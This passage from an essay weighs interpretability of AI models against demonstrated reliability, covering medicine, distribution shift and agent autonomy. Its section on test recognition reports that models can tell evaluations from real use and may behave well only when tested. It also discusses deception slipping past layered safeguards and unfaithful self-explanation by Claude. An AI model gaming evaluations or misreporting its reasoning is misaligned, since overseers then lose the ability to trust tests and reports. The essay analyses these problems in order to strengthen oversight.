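Rudin allows for this in her proposals. One is to ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions, but only where a readable model performs equally well. A weaker one is to require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Either rule could change how companies score borrowers or defendants but would have little effect on chatbots. She thinks the main obstacle is commercial, since it is hard to charge for a model that consists of three short rules.

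### Demonstrated reliability

A third group thinks careful evidence that a system works is enough. The philosopher Alex John London defended this view in 2019 by pointing to medicine. Doctors still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without knowing exactly why it helps. Because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, London thinks regulators should ask for evidence that an AI system is accurate for a stated purpose rather than an explanation of how it works.

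Doctors can have a good account of what a drug does and still be wrong about whether patients should take it, as a US trial reported in 1991 showed. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, and two drugs were known to suppress them. Many doctors therefore expected the drugs to save lives. In the trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

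Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expressed the same view on Twitter in 2020. He imagined a cancer patient choosing between a human surgeon who cures 80 per cent of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90 per cent but can't explain how it works. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal, and it is hard to say yes. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites Watson and colleagues, who go further and argue that doctors have a duty to use whatever gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

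Hinton's question assumes that the patient knows the 90 per cent figure applies to her, in this hospital and this year, which is the hardest thing to establish in practice. The pneumonia networks also had the better figures, but they would have been dangerous for patients with asthma. If the figure comes from a randomised trial on patients like her, London and Hinton are right, and a ban would lead to deaths.

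Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that looking inside a black box can't give users the trust they lack. Suppose a program produces a diagram of how a black box reached its diagnosis. The doctor needs a reason to believe that the diagram is accurate, but the program that drew it is also an algorithm too complicated for anyone to follow. Explaining that program would only raise the same question. Durán and Jongsma propose relying on evidence from outside the algorithm, an approach they call computational reliabilism. This evidence includes formal checks of the software, a record of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

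This argument works against explanations that people accept because they look convincing. It doesn't apply to Rudin's readable models, which need no second program to explain them, or to explanations that people can test by experiment. Nanda and colleagues could test their explanation of the addition network by removing the five frequencies and seeing the network's error rise.

Durán and Jongsma claim only that a reliable algorithm can justify a doctor in believing a diagnosis. Whether to act on the diagnosis is another question, and depends on what the patient wants and what else is wrong with her. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that the two questions are hard to separate. An algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, which neither doctor nor patient can find and question.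 They also point out that Durán and Jongsma in one passage call transparency necessary for establishing reliability, which seems to contradict their main claim.

In 2020, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as a way to detect discrimination or to justify relying on a result, and that they may be able to get it more directly. A lender worried about discrimination, for instance, can compare the model's decisions on applicants who differ only in sex. But a direct check requires someone to know what to check for, and examining how a model works can reveal problems nobody had thought of. The researchers in the pneumonia study had no reason to check how the model treated asthma until they saw the rule.

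### Whether mechanism is the wrong level

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott accept that people should study the inside of AI models but think most researchers study it at the wrong scale. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare large models to the weather. They argue that researchers who trace neurons are making the same mistake as a meteorologist who tries to predict rain by following each molecule of air.

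They also argue that an advanced model is probably too large to explain briefly. Researchers would like an explanation that a person can keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, but the model's weights fill terabytes, so the explanation would have to compress it about a billionfold. If this were possible, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. Much of its size is there to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers, so a short explanation will leave out those cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

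The argument assumes that a useful explanation must be a short account of the whole model. Nobody can summarize the Linux kernel in a paragraph either, but its maintainers can look up the part that failed. A short explanation can also reveal an unusual case in which a model fails. Once OpenAI's researchers knew that one part of their small model averaged its signal for opening brackets, they could predict that the model would fail on long lists.

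Hendrycks and Hiscott make a better argument from the field's record. They describe a 2021 study in which the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT shared a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when the researchers switched to another dataset. In 2023, DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task. The parts it found worked less well when the researchers slightly changed the format of the questions. In AI Frontiers, they call the practical returns "roughly nonexistent". That was a fair complaint in May 2025, but the bracket prediction later that year is a clear exception, although it concerned a very small model.

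They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that accompanies a trait such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken that pattern. They note in support that a model often keeps its general behaviour after someone removes entire layers, which suggests that no single part matters much. Hendrycks helped to develop representation engineering, so he has an interest in promoting it.

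The comparison with the weather helps them less than it seems to. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they have equations for pressure, temperature and wind, and can check their forecasts every day. Nobody has comparable equations for honesty in a network. A pattern that accompanies honest answers in one set of prompts may fail in the next, as the BERT neuron's pattern did. In AuditBench, the tool meant to make models more honest left the auditor worse off.

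### One safeguard among several

In a May 2025 essay, Nanda argued that neither interpretability nor testing from outside is likely to give highly reliable protection against deception by very advanced AI. Interpretability tools miss part of what a model does, so a search that finds no deceptive goal doesn't prove that there is none. He still wants to use these tools as one layer of protection among several. Responding to Cammarata's neurons, he accepted that researchers may make sense of some of what a neuron does but thought it would be hard to guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times.

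Adding layers can help a great deal if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a developer has three checks, and each misses one dangerous fault in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one fault in a thousand. But if the same faults tend to escape every check, all three will still miss nearly one in ten.

Different checks on a language model may well miss the same problems. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass a behavioural test and write an innocent-looking chain of thought while taking it. A check on its internal activity might then be useful even if it misses a lot, as long as it catches some problems the other checks miss. This is probably the best argument for interpretability that doesn't depend on its ever being complete. Thompson and Layzell's analysis of the tone circuit was also incomplete, but it still ruled out one kind of failure.

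The weakness of this position is that it provides no criterion for when to stop. Any company can list several safeguards, and nobody knows how to measure how often they would fail at the same time against a system more capable than any built so far.

### When conditions change

Anyone who relies on a track record assumes that the future will resemble the past. Véliz and colleagues describe how this could go wrong in a hospital. An algorithm correctly learns to diagnose more severe cancer in patients from one postcode, where a factory is releasing something toxic. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still treats the postcode as a sign of severe cancer, so patients have surgery they don't need. Nobody notices, because a patient whose harmless tumour has been removed looks like a patient who has been cured.

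In 2018, researchers tested a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. According to *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies*, the network did very well at first, but its performance fell sharply on X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were seriously ill. Rudin says the network was picking up the word "portable" in the images.

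Demonstrated reliability is not enough when conditions change and the failures are hard to see. More testing can sometimes solve this problem. The researchers found the X-ray problem by testing the network on outside data, and Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal the unnecessary surgery. A hospital willing to pay for such trials can repeat them every few years, but it can't rely on them to find failures so serious that even one is unacceptable.

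Someone who could see that the algorithm used the postcode might have thought to check whether the factory was still open. But explanations can go out of date too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this problem with Goodfire's claims that neurons have clear meanings, and asks which texts the claims rest on. The post suggests testing the same neurons on gibberish, jailbreaks, and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a standard that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested failed to meet this standard even for ordinary conversations.

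### When a model can recognise a test

Behavioural testing is also less reliable if a system can detect a test and behave differently during it, which does not require intelligence. Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in his isolated test, and Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions when it detected the conditions of an official test.

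Language models can also often recognise a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed several models transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and asked which were which. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. The study tested only whether models can tell the difference when asked, so it doesn't show that they act on it. Later models may be better at telling the two apart.

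Horvitz and West also say that as models become more aware of evaluations, they may produce the answers that evaluators expect. TechRadar reports that the two want developers to supplement standard benchmarks with tests closer to real use.

Some testing is still useful when a model can recognise tests. If a model misbehaves in a test that it recognises, the misbehaviour is still evidence of a problem. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because it may last only as long as the test. This partly supports Amodei's second premise, but not the claim that only explaining the mechanism can help. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the Volkswagen software by measuring emissions on the open road, without reading any code. Ofria solved his problem by measuring copying rates in the main population. Developers can likewise watch what models do in real use, if they can tolerate the failures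 that this reveals.

Looking inside a model has an advantage if behavioural tests can't show how it acts when it doesn't recognise a test. In 2025, Anthropic searched Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity for patterns that accompanied recognising a test, and suppressed them during the test. In some cases the model then behaved somewhat worse. The researchers could do this without fully understanding how the model worked, but they had to find the right patterns and could not be sure they had found them all.

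### Drugs and human experts

Both sides of the debate cite drugs as examples. Jonathan Zittrain, a law and technology scholar, uses aspirin to illustrate what he calls intellectual debt, which people take on when they use an answer before they can explain why it works. He thinks this debt is often worth taking on, but that it makes it harder to tell when a system is malfunctioning or when someone is manipulating it. The debt also grows when systems interact. For example, two drugs that are safe separately can be harmful together.

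Véliz and colleagues point out two differences between aspirin and algorithms. First, aspirin always works in the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A developer can remove most of this difference by freezing the weights, though the world around the model will still change. Second, people choose how to build an algorithm, whereas nobody chose how aspirin works. A doctor in 1950 couldn't prescribe a version of aspirin that was easier to understand, but a hospital buying a risk model may have that option. If it does, the analogy with aspirin doesn't justify choosing the opaque model.

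The analogy with drugs fails in another way for language models, because a general-purpose model does something different for every user, and some users try to make it misbehave. A pill has a few effects on the body, and a trial can measure the ones that matter. Trial evidence supports using an opaque system for one stated purpose, which is all that London asked for, but gives much less support to using a system with no stated purpose.

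People who think critics hold AI to an unfair standard compare it with human experts. They argue that nobody bans surgeons because their brains are opaque, so an AI surgeon shouldn't have to explain itself. Sarkar (2022) notes that minds are unknowable to others and even to themselves. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned its position.

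An article from Warwick Business School argues that people earn trust by justifying what they do, responding to criticism and staying consistent from one situation to the next, and that if an AI system can do the same, its opacity may matter less than people think.

The double-standard argument is correct that requiring a complete account of the mechanism would disqualify every human expert. But people's trust in surgeons depends on a lot of background knowledge. Surgeons train in the same world where they later work, and people have long experience of how humans fail, such as when they are tired or drunk. Nobody has that kind of experience with a new model, whose mistakes can be quite unlike a person's. Copies of a model also share its faults, so a mistake that would be limited to one surgeon could happen at once in every hospital that uses the model.

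The proposed substitutes are weaker evidence in an AI system too. A language model can give a good justification that doesn't describe what it did, as Claude did when researchers asked how it had added two numbers. The stocking experiment shows that human explanations can be wrong in the same way, which is a reason to test both kinds rather than trust them because they sound good.

### Autonomy and permissions

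How well people need to understand a system depends on how much it can do between human checks and whether they can undo what it does. Amodei's fourth premise implies that they need to understand a system better when it can act on its own, but autonomy alone doesn't create that need. A thermostat runs unsupervised all winter, and its owner needs to know almost nothing about it. When an opaque system proposes a circuit design, engineers can verify the design before they build it. But an opaque agent that can send money or delete files may do damage before anyone checks.

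*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) takes its examples from the military, where problems of opacity and autonomy are especially acute. It points out that when a system has learned part of its own program, people may be unable to tell which parts came from its designers and which from the training data. A commander therefore can't assume that such a system will interpret an order as a soldier would. The paper relies on the users' practical judgement, which armies already train. That may help an officer decide whether to use the system, but it can't help much with decisions the system makes faster than she can follow.

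*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers make an agent's plans, tool choices and intermediate steps comprehensible to the people responsible for it. It calls this legibility, as distinct from auditability, which requires only that someone can reconstruct what the agent did. The Hugging Face investigators could reconstruct much of the attack from the agents' messages and transcripts, but only after it had ended. The document also recommends that organisations using agents choose which consequential decisions an agent should flag to users as they happen.

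Legibility in this sense concerns what an agent plans and does, so a developer could provide it without explaining any of the model's weights. It is useful only if the record of those plans and actions is faithful, and an agent's own account of its reasoning may not be. A faithful record matters more when the agent could do more damage before the next check.

The more autonomy a system has, therefore, the more its developers need to know about when it will fail, but understanding its mechanism is only one way to find out. Developers can also reduce what they need to know by restricting what the agent can do. If it can read files but not delete them, nobody has to know when it would delete the wrong one. But each restriction makes the agent less useful, which gives companies a reason to lift restrictions before they know enough to do without them.
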